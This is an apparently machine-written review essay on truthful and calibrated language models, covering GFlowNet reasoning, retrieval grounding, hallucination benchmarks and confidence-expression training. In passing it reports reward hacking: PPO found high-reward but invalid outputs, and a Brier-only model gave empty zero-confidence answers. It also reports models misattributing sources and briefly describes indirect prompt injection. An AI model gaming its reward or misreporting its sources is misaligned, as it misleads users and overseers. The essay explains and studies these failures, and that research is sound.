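Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a network to maximize expected reward. On the bridge problem, a network that fully succeeded would always output "closed", because that explanation has the highest reward. Averaging its samples would give a probability of 100%. The network would be overconfident even if it had sampled all three explanations during training.

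Hu and colleagues showed the difference by asking a version of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100. It produced some numbers far more often than others. They then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, rewarding every valid number equally. After this training, most outputs were valid numbers, but the distribution remained very uneven because the model could not raise its reward by replacing one valid number with another.

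GFlowNet training made the numbers almost perfectly evenly distributed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

### The first experiments on reasoning in language models

Hu and colleagues, including Bengio, were the first to apply this approach to a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. They treat the chain of thought as a latent variable Z between a question X and an answer Y. In one of their examples, which begins with "The cat was hungry" and ends with "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry," a good Z is "She ate a mouse."

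The reward is the probability that a language model assigns to the question X, the chain of thought Z and the answer Y as one continuous text. A chain of thought gets a high reward if it plausibly continues the question and makes the answer plausible. The researchers train a copy of the language model as a GFlowNet to write chains with probability proportional to their reward.

The infilling experiment used five-sentence stories. The model saw the first three sentences and the last one, and had to write the fourth. The researchers trained the model on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. They compared each new sentence with the original using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. GFlowNet training scored 0.184, ordinary supervised fine-tuning 0.094 and prompting alone 0.081. GPT-4, used as a judge, ranked the methods in the same order.

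In the classification experiment, GPT-J classified sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. For each sentence, the trained model generated ten possible reasons, and GPT-J gave an answer based on each one. The majority answer became the final classification. This roughly approximates the sum over explanations, using ten samples in place of all possible reasons.

The method helped most when labeled examples were scarce. With ten examples, it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With twenty, the figures were 81.1% and 69.1%. With fifty, supervised fine-tuning was slightly better, at 89.7% against 87.7%.

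The arithmetic experiment had the largest gains. GPT-J had to add and subtract several numbers using a calculator that could handle only two at a time, so it had to plan the steps. The researchers gave the GFlowNet 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers, all containing three or four numbers, and then also tested it on problems with five. The table gives the share of correct answers:

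| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO did badly partly because the reward was flawed. GPT-J could not reliably distinguish good reasoning from bad, and PPO found sequences that earned high rewards but were not valid instructions to the calculator. Hu and colleagues argue that the GFlowNet did better because it did not concentrate on one way of earning a high reward.

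This flaw matters more if the aim is to find out what is true. The reward measures how probable a text is according to a language model, so a popular myth with a familiar justification could receive a high reward. Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet would then sample from a mistaken posterior. In the bridge example, if the language model gave copying a prior of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, exact inference would put the probability of a closure at 0.996, almost as overconfident as the estimate that leaves copying out.

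Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "improves inference but not the knowledge in the LM" (language model), and that it does not address hallucination or miscalibration. They suggest that future work could use the spread of a GFlowNet's samples to measure uncertainty.

### Tests in which the right distribution is known

A model can become more accurate without sampling explanations at the right rates. A stricter test compares the network's samples with the exact distribution, on a problem small enough for a computer to calculate that distribution.

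Small causal graphs are suitable for this. Suppose a study finds that people who exercise more also sleep better. It may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether exercise improves sleep or sleep makes exercise easier. Each explanation corresponds to a different graph and leads to different advice. In *Generative Flow Networks*, a doctoral thesis that Bengio supervised, Deleu (2024) trains GFlowNets to sample such graphs from the posterior, which keeps both explanations under consideration.

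Deleu's GFlowNets build a graph by adding arrows one at a time. A graph with three arrows can be built in six orders, while a graph with one arrow can be built in only one. Without a correction, the sampler would favor graphs that it can build in many orders. The balance conditions correct for this by requiring the flows from all the orders to add up to the graph's reward. Text does not have this complication, since a language model writes each sentence in a single order.

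With only a few variables, a computer can score every graph and calculate the exact posterior. In a thesis, Deleu compared GFlowNets with exact posteriors on small graphs and found that GFlowNets can approximate the posterior over both the graphs and the strengths of the causal links. Deleu then applied them to simulated systems of 20 variables and to measurements of signaling proteins in cells.

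*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) reports a similar test, this time with masks that switch off parts of a neural network. The researchers could calculate exactly how often each mask should appear. The GFlowNet came very close to these frequencies with about 1% of the computation needed for the exact answer. Its remaining errors were small, but too large to be sampling noise. On one measure of distance between distributions, its confidence intervals overlapped with those for samples from the exact distribution in only 13.9% of cases.

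These results show that GFlowNets can come close to an exact posterior when the possibilities are well defined and a program can compute the reward reliably. Explanations of what people write don't meet either condition, because there is no fixed list of them and a developer needs another model to estimate how well each one accounts for the evidence.

### Longer reasoning and a different reward

Later researchers have applied GFlowNets to mathematics, puzzles and prompts for image generators, according to a short survey in *GFlowPO* (2026). Much of the recent work involves training models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The reward usually depends on whether a program confirms that the final answer is correct.

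This changes what the model learns to sample. In Zhu and colleagues' method, each response should appear in proportion to

π(y) × exp(βr),

where π(y) is the probability that the original model would write response y, r is the reward and β is a number that sets how much the reward counts. If β is 8 and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct response gets about 3,000 times as much weight as a wrong response that the original model was equally likely to write. The target is therefore a varied set of correct solutions. It is not a distribution of belief over what might be true, and developers can use it only for questions whose answers they can check.

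Researchers also have to depart from the exact method when the reasoning is long. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so it can become very large for long texts. Zhu and colleagues found that this made training unstable on responses of up to 8,000 tokens, and they stabilized it by dividing the logarithm by the response's length. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, reports that one standard GFlowNet objective needs a reward at every token, which is infeasible for chains of thousands of tokens.

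*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum over chains of thought with a lower bound on its logarithm. Training estimates this bound from samples and raises it. The bound equals the true value only if the samples follow the exact posterior. Using several chains at once tightens the bound. Zhou and colleagues also average over tokens to reduce noise, which they acknowledge introduces some bias.

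The bridge example shows that such a bound may penalize a missing explanation only slightly. The logarithm of the full total, 0.060088, is −2.81, and a sampler that never proposes copying can reach at most −2.99. That difference of only 0.18 corresponds to a rise in the answer from 0.83 to 0.998.

Using these samplers on new questions raises another difficulty. Zhou and colleagues train one model to write chains of thought with the correct answer as a hint, and use its output to train the model that will work without the hint. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) warns that this kind of training may neglect some of the reasoning a model needs when it sees only the question. For a truth estimator, the hint would often be unavailable even in training, because nobody has labeled which explanation of a report is correct.

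### Does better accuracy mean better inference?

Zhu and colleagues used a method called FlowRL to train models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Across six mathematics tests, FlowRL beat two reward-maximizing methods on average. It beat PPO by 5.1% and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question, by 10.0%. The model also produced more varied solutions. These results suggest that it may have learned to match the target distribution.

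Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found evidence against this. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate the total Z for each question. When Liu and colleagues replaced the network's output with random numbers, average accuracy did not fall. On an artificial target with three separate peaks, FlowRL's samples were spread almost evenly rather than reproducing the peaks, whether it used the learned total or random numbers.

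Liu and colleagues therefore removed the extra network. By the balance condition, every response implies a value for the total, which is its reward divided by its probability. Their method, GFlowRL, averages the logarithms of these implied totals over a group of responses to the same question. The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters did on the six mathematics tests:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
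|---|---|
| None | 23.0% |
| GRPO | 32.5% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% |
| FlowRL with random numbers for the total | 36.2% |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% |

FlowRL beat GRPO even though it had apparently not learned the quantity it needed to match the target distribution. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model samples from the right distribution.

GFlowRL's estimate of the total has its own weakness, because it depends on which explanations are sampled. In the bridge example, if the network proposes "closed" 95% of the time and copying 4% of the time, the implied totals are 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053 and 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25. When the group includes both explanations, these totals differ, so training has an error to correct. But if every sample in the group is "closed", the implied totals are all the same, and nothing in the group shows that copying is missing.

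Liu and colleagues prove that, without the adjustment for length, training on their objective would reach the intended target if it succeeded completely. They add that the proof does not guarantee that real training will reach that target.

The largest model in these experiments was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. GFlowRL raised its average score on the mathematics tests from 81.3% to 83.4%, about one percentage point above the 82.4% reached with GRPO, a standard method. FlowRL failed to train the model. GFlowRL ran for only 30 training steps, compared with 100 for GRPO, because computing power was limited.

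Liu and colleagues' main results cover accuracy and the diversity of solutions, not calibration. When another language model rated diversity on a five-point scale, GFlowRL scored 3.93 and GRPO 1.21. Diversity helps a model find explanations that a reward maximizer would miss, but it does not show that the model finds them at the right rates. A model could write five different solutions to a problem and still be badly wrong about the chance that any of them is correct.

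### From reasoning chains to graphs of statements

A chain of thought is hard to judge as true or false because it can mix facts, guesses and instructions. The Explainer in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead proposes separate true-or-false statements, and the paper cites Hu and colleagues' work as a precedent for it. The Explainer can also propose a graph of which statements depend on which others, so that the software can multiply the Predictor's conditional probabilities.

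In the bridge example, the graph might start with whether the bridge is closed. The Predictor would give "open" a prior probability of 0.90. If the bridge is open, the probability that one paper copied the other's error is 0.02 / 0.90, or about 2.2%. The probability of the two reports in that case is 0.50. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.90 × 0.022 × 0.50 ≈ 0.01, the same product as in the first table.

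Breaking up the answer this way shows the user which facts are worth checking. If a user calls both newspapers and learns that each sent its own reporter to the bridge, that rules out copying, and the probability of a closure rises to 0.998. The incomplete sampler produced the same number before the evidence supported it.

The graph also allows a check that needs no known answers. The Predictor can estimate the probability of a closure directly, without the Explainer, and this estimate should equal the sum over the explanations. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this check to seven existing language models on small problems. The two estimates differed by less than 2 percentage points on average for the best two models, but some of the others were persistently inconsistent. A mismatch means that at least one estimate is wrong, but matching estimates can both be wrong, since a model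 that doesn't account for copying could give 0.998 both times.

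## Supplying the missing facts through retrieval

When a language model gives a wrong birthday because its training text mentioned the right one at most once, the simplest remedy is to give it the date. Retrieval grounding does this by searching the web or a collection of documents after the user asks a question, then having the model answer from the results. It works very well on short factual questions, but less well when an answer has to report in detail what its sources contain, or when the search finds relevant documents that don't contain the answer.

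### Why look facts up

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each passage of training text slightly changes these shared weights, so the model has thousands of chances to learn a fact that appears on thousands of pages, but very few to learn one that appears on a single page. Training on other text can then weaken what the model learned about the rarer fact. A database stores both facts equally well. Its owner can correct an entry without retraining the model, and a reader can look up the entry to check an answer.

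Lewis, Perez and colleagues gave the method its usual name, often shortened to RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected a pretrained language model to a searchable memory and fine-tuned the combination to write answers. The combined system set records on three question-answering tests and wrote more specific, varied and factual text than a leading model without the memory. They also pointed to two other weaknesses of knowledge held only in weights: a model cannot easily show where a fact came from, and developers cannot easily update that knowledge.

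An experiment in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that rare facts are the problem. The researchers asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks shown in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations, then asked the same questions about artworks and papers they had made up. But the models abstained more often on the invented items and answered wrongly more often about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, enough to encourage a guess but not enough to make it right. If so, partial information can be worse than none, which matters for retrieval because searches often return partial information too.

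### From a question to a cited answer

Without retrieval, a model turns a question x into an answer y. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes retrieval as adding outside knowledge to x, so that the answer depends on both the question and the documents. A typical system searches for documents, selects passages from them, writes an answer and cites its sources, and each step can fail. Suppose a user asks when a small town's public library opened, and the right answer is 1913.

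The search may look for pages that share words with the question, or it may compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A word search could miss the one useful page if that page calls the library a "reading room". Either search could return a page about the library in another town with the same name.

Whole documents are often too long to give to the model, so the system selects the passages that seem most relevant. It might keep a paragraph about the library's architect and drop the one about its opening. Some search services return only short excerpts from each page, so a date in a table or footnote may not reach the model.

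Next, the model has to read the passages correctly. If one states that builders finished the library in 1911 and that it opened two years later, the model might wrongly give 1911 as the opening year. It might also ignore the passage and answer from its weights.

Finally, the citation can be wrong even when the date is right. It may point to a page that doesn't exist, or to a real page about the library that doesn't mention when it opened.

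Small failure rates add up over these steps. If each of the four worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 81% of the time. The user can't easily tell whether a step failed, or which one, because the answer is fluent and has a link either way.

### Results with and without search

Retrieval has nearly solved SimpleQA, the test on which o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking, a larger model, reached 95.1% with web search. About 3% of the test's questions or answers contain errors, so there is little room for improvement. On questions whose short answers can be found by searching, models without retrieval evidently failed mostly because they lacked the facts.

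Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because such tests had become too easy. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and adds two follow-up questions to each. Outside programming, the model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim.

An automated judge then extracts individual claims from the answers. For each claim, it first checks whether the cited source exists and the citation details are correct. It then checks whether the source supports the claim, downloading the full text if necessary. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires that answers "should not change over time", so the claim fails the second check.

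The judge counts a claim as a hallucination if it fails either check, so even a true claim counts if its citation is wrong. For programming, the judge instead looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and one of these is enough to fail the whole response.

The researchers ran two of the models both with and without web search. The table shows the share of claims, or of responses in the case of programming, that the judge counted as hallucinations:

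| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. Most of the improvement came in research and medicine. With search, the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance, since the researchers sampled at most 1,500 claims per model in law and 600 responses in programming, but there is no sign that search helped in either case.

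The two checks show that, with search, the models nearly always found real papers but often misreported their contents. On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with bad citations from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But the cited source still did not support 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's.

One practical reason, according to Fan and colleagues, is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited research papers more often, which may explain some of the gap between them. Another reason may be that paper titles appear all over the web, while detailed findings often appear only in the full text. A model that can't open the paper then has to fill in the details from its weights,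 which hold little information about them.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, and hallucination rates rose with each round on the subjects that required citations. A model's earlier answers are part of its input, so an invented source in the first answer can serve as a false document for the second.

The judge is imperfect too. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with their consensus 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was right, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on that second question. An error rate of about one in eight is large next to a measured hallucination rate of 30%, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

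### Keeping to a supplied document

A test can remove the search altogether by giving the model the document. Any unsupported statement must then come from how the model reads and writes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests from Google, includes one of this kind, called Grounding, and a separate one in which models answer questions with a search tool. These are the accuracy scores for five models:

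| Model | Supplied document | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |

The tests use different questions, so a model's two scores are not directly comparable, but the rankings are more informative. A model that answers well with search evidently doesn't always keep to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro was far better than its predecessor at answering with search but somewhat worse at keeping to a document. OpenAI's o3 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5 with search but scored 26 percentage points lower with a supplied document.

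Newer models do better on at least one narrow version of this task. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, last updated in August 2026, tests whether models invent a figure when asked for one that a document does not contain. The document appears at the beginning, middle or end of a very long text. Over 204 questions, GPT-5.5 passed 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, passed every time. Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 81.4% of the time, so not every recent model did this reliably.

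Noticing that a number is missing is easier than summarizing a long argument without distorting it. Tests of summaries have also had to become harder. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarize documents, replaced its original test because the best models had similarly high scores.

### Legal research and news

Retrieval should work well for law, because publishers keep large, curated collections of real court decisions. Several companies advertised on that basis. Casetext described retrieval as "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

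The Stanford University study *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these promises in the first preregistered evaluation of such products, with its method set in advance. It examined Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They did so less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but a lawyer would still have had to check every answer.

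Invented documents in the database are unlikely to explain these errors. A genuine decision can still mislead, for example if a later court overruled it, and some of the Stanford questions concern changes in the law. Fan and colleagues took 200 of HalluHard's 250 legal questions from the Stanford study. Nearly two years after that study, the two models they tested with search had hallucination rates of 33% and 36% on law. These rates aren't directly comparable with the Stanford study's, because Fan and colleagues scored individual claims over three rounds of conversation and used the open web, but they suggest that legal questions remained hard for much stronger models.

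The largest test on news comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which can search the web. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to their companion guide.

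The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. The Sofia Globe, a Bulgarian news site, reported that these included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, and that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% figure is the closest of the three to a hallucination rate, because an answer can be true and still fail to name its source.

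Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers and significant sourcing problems in 72%. The others were all below 25% on sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35% for significant problems of any kind. That average supports the EBU's (2025) conclusion that the problem was not tied to any one assistant, but Gemini's results raised the overall figure of 45% considerably.

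The results had improved since a BBC study published in February 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares a rate of 51% in that study, which asked about BBC news, with 37% in the later study. The 37% figure presumably covers only comparable answers, since the later study's overall rate was 45%.

### When the passages don't settle the question

A system should abstain when it finds nothing useful, but it often finds something that looks useful. Joren and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Sufficient Context* by separating questions according to whether the retrieved passages were sufficient, meaning that the answer could be inferred from them. Language models labeled the passages, and a language model also sorted the answers into correct, abstained and hallucinated.

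They found that insufficient passages can lead a model to answer wrongly when it would have abstained without any passages. In the library example, a model with no documents might abstain when asked for the date. Given a page about the building's completion in 1911, it may answer with that year instead.

The harm is easy to miss in a single accuracy figure. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, and the search returns sufficient passages for 60 of them. These numbers are invented:

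| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions, no passages | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 60 questions, sufficient passages | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 questions, insufficient passages | 8 | 22 | 10 |
| All 100 questions, with passages | 63 | 27 | 10 |

Retrieval more than triples the right answers and nearly triples the wrong ones. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the score rises from 10 to 36. If a wrong answer loses three points, as it might in medicine, the score falls from −10 to −18. Retrieval is then worth using only if the model can abstain on more of the 40 questions that its passages don't settle.

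A developer could add a step that checks whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before the model answers, but sufficiency is often a matter of degree. Most libraries open soon after construction ends, so a passage saying that a library was completed in 1911 makes it fairly likely, but not certain, that it opened that year. Labeling the passage "sufficient" or "insufficient" involves an unstated judgment about how likely the answer is and how much risk is acceptable, so a system that uses retrieval still needs calibrated confidence.

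A model should also disclose when it hasn't done a search that the task called for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the search tool is unavailable for a task that would normally require it. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that training can greatly reduce this failure.

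False sources are harder to deal with. According to ASIS International, some answers in the news study presented satire or opinion as fact. If a model accurately summarizes a satirical article, its answer will be wrong, but checking it against the article would not reveal the error.

When retrieved sources conflict, the model has to choose which to rely on. Search systems rank pages largely by how well they match the question, which is a poor guide to whether they are true. Counting how many pages support each answer doesn't work either, because several may have copied the same mistake. A truth estimator is supposed to account for this, which retrieval alone does not do.

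Some pages also contain instructions meant to take control of any AI system that reads them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's figures show rapid progress against it. In one set of internal tests, the average defense success rate rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. But a model that ignores every planted instruction can still rely on a planted falsehood, which looks like any other statement on the page.

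For some questions, such as whether it will rain on a certain day in 2030, no document contains the answer. Retrieval can supply relevant evidence, such as past rainfall, but the model still has to estimate a probability from it or abstain.

### Better search agents and citation checks

Defenders of retrieval can reply that many of these failures come from shallow searching. A person who found only the library's completion date would keep looking. Search agents also do this, reading what they find and then trying new queries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp, a test of questions whose answers are very hard to find on the web. These models are much newer than the ones in the legal, news and HalluHard studies, so the error rates in those studies probably overstate those of today's best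 systems.

However, BrowseComp mainly measures the search step. Its questions have short, known answers, so it doesn't test whether a model abstains when there is no answer or accurately reports what a long document says. The HalluHard results show how much a model's performance can differ across these skills.

Fan and colleagues expect progress on detailed, cited answers. They think more computation and stronger checking, including reading the full text of sources, can reduce the errors in these answers. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

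Their judge gives some idea of what checking could achieve, since a developer could run a similar program on each answer before the user sees it. Suppose 30 of 100 claims lack support in the cited source, and the checker classifies 88% of both supported and unsupported claims correctly. It would catch about 26 of the 30 bad claims and wrongly reject about 8 of the 70 good ones. About 5% of the remaining 65 or so claims would be unsupported, down from 30%.

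This estimate is optimistic if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer, and the 88% comes from a small sample of research questions. Checking can be affordable. Fan and colleagues' judge cost about a third as much as having an OpenAI model search the web and verify the claims itself, and the search queries for checking ten responses cost about 11 cents. A developer could also use the checker's results to make the model search again instead of just deleting claims. In the library example, the checker could flag that the page gives only the completion date, and the model could then search for the opening date and find that it was 1913.

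## Training models to state how confident they are

Uncertainty-expression fine-tuning trains a model to tell the reader when an answer is a guess, on the assumption that the model already has a usable signal of its own reliability. For example, if a search finds only a library's completion date, the model can reasonably guess when the library opened, but the reader needs to know that it is a guess. Standard training "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty", according to Mehul Damani, a doctoral student quoted in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department.

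In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that a model can have information about whether its answers are right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, the model stated a confidence of 90% or more on almost every answer. Given one right answer and one wrong one, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence would have picked the right one no more often than chance. Choosing by the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answers would have picked the right one 72% of the time.

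Those token probabilities were still far too high to show to users, because the model usually reached an answer during its reasoning and then wrote it with near certainty. On SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, using them to pick the right answer worked less than half the time. They may therefore be a weak signal for the questions on which models often hallucinate.

Researchers usually report results as a calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps. A model that always states 95% and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.35. Always stating 60% would bring the error to zero, but the test with pairs of right and wrong answers would show that the model's stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

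### Labels from past accuracy

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the first of three main methods in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They worked with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and chose arithmetic because the model's strengths and weaknesses there differed greatly from people's, so copying how confident people sound would not have helped it.

The researchers sorted addition and subtraction problems into about a hundred types by operation, number of digits and how the numbers were written. GPT-3 answered 100 problems of each type. If it got 59 right, they labeled every answer of that type "59%", including the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 10,000 questions with its own answers and these labels. They held the answers fixed, so the training could change the model's stated confidence but not its accuracy.

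One version replaced percentages with five labels from "lowest" to "highest". Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better, so the model evidently learned what each label meant from the training examples, without relying on the word's ordinary meaning.

Lin and colleagues tested the model on two unfamiliar kinds of problem. One kind had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and the other involved multiplication and division. The table gives the calibration errors:

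| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage after fine-tuning | 0.164 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, no fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after fine-tuning on right and wrong answers | 0.384 | 0.071 |
| The same confidence for every question | 0.311 | 0.085 |

The problems with several right answers were much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy across problem types of 65%, compared with 21% in training. The fine-tuned model therefore needed to state higher confidence than it had in training, and it did, but not by enough. On multiplication and division, always stating the same confidence gave less than half the fine-tuned model's calibration error. The two were almost equal on the Brier score, which also rewards stating higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

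A correct answer such as "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. A model trained on these labels could learn to judge how hard a question looks and ignore whether its answer is right. To test this, Lin and colleagues built a simple statistical model that used only the digits, the operation and the number format. Its calibration error was higher than GPT-3's, at 0.31 compared with 0.24 on problems with several answers and 0.19 compared with 0.11 on multiplication and division. Surface features therefore don't explain everything GPT-3 learned. But they may explain a good deal of it, since the Brier scores on problems with several answers were nearly identical, at 0.297 and 0.290.

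Better evidence for the diagnosis is that GPT-3, with 50 labeled examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model. Those examples cover only a tiny part of the range of problems, so Lin and colleagues think GPT-3 already had the relevant information and the examples showed it what to report.

### Wording that supports a good forecast

A percentage is easy to interpret after a short answer, but less so after an answer of a paragraph or more. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines long text as well calibrated if, after reading it, people give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions.

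Their training has two steps. First, the original model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second language model merges them into one that states confidence in each claim based on how often it appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph should give roughly those chances. The researchers fine-tune the original model to write such paragraphs directly.

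The second step is reinforcement learning. A "reader" program takes the model's paragraph and a related question, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The model's reward is mainly the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

One test question asked what Hiram Percy Maxim, inventor of the car muffler, invented for guns. A model trained only to be correct credited him with the Maxim machine gun. After confidence training, the model put the chances at 50% for the Maxim gun, 25% for the silencer and 25% for the machine gun. A reader who accepted these numbers would give the right answer, the silencer, a probability of 0.25, for a reward of log 0.25 ≈ −1.39. The paragraph from the model trained only to be correct never mentions a silencer, so a reader relying on it would give the right answer almost no probability, and the reward would be far lower.

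Band and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using questions from the trivia test TriviaQA. They compared the result with the same model after reinforcement learning for correctness alone:

| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, confidence training | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, confidence training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated readers | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
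| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Science exam questions | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, scored by claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

Almost any sensible hedging would have improved on the comparison model's calibration. That model expressed no doubt, so readers treated its answers as certain and its calibration error equaled its error rate, which was 36.7% on TriviaQA, for example.

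Other comparisons are more demanding. Llama 2 7B had a calibration error of 0.257 on TriviaQA when its prompt contained eight merged paragraphs as examples. The first step of training lowered the error to 0.166, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.108. Simply asking GPT-4 for probabilities lowered its calibration error only from 0.220 to 0.212.

### Adding confidence to the reward

The third method is Damani and colleagues' own. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyzes what might be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

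R = c − (q − c)².

The first term rewards a correct answer and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. The table shows what a model earns if it is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward when right | Reward when wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.2375 |

As with the rain forecasts, exaggerating lowers the average reward. If the reward depended only on correctness, the average would be 0.60 in both cases, and training would not favor a stated confidence of 60%.

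In general, an answer with probability p of being right earns an average of

p² − (q − p)².

The second term disappears when the model states q = p. The first term grows with p, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model states its confidence accurately, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns nothing.

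Some other rewards encourage this last case. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can cause the same failure, even when the reward for correctness is kept. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn an average of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the zero the model would get for a deliberate error.

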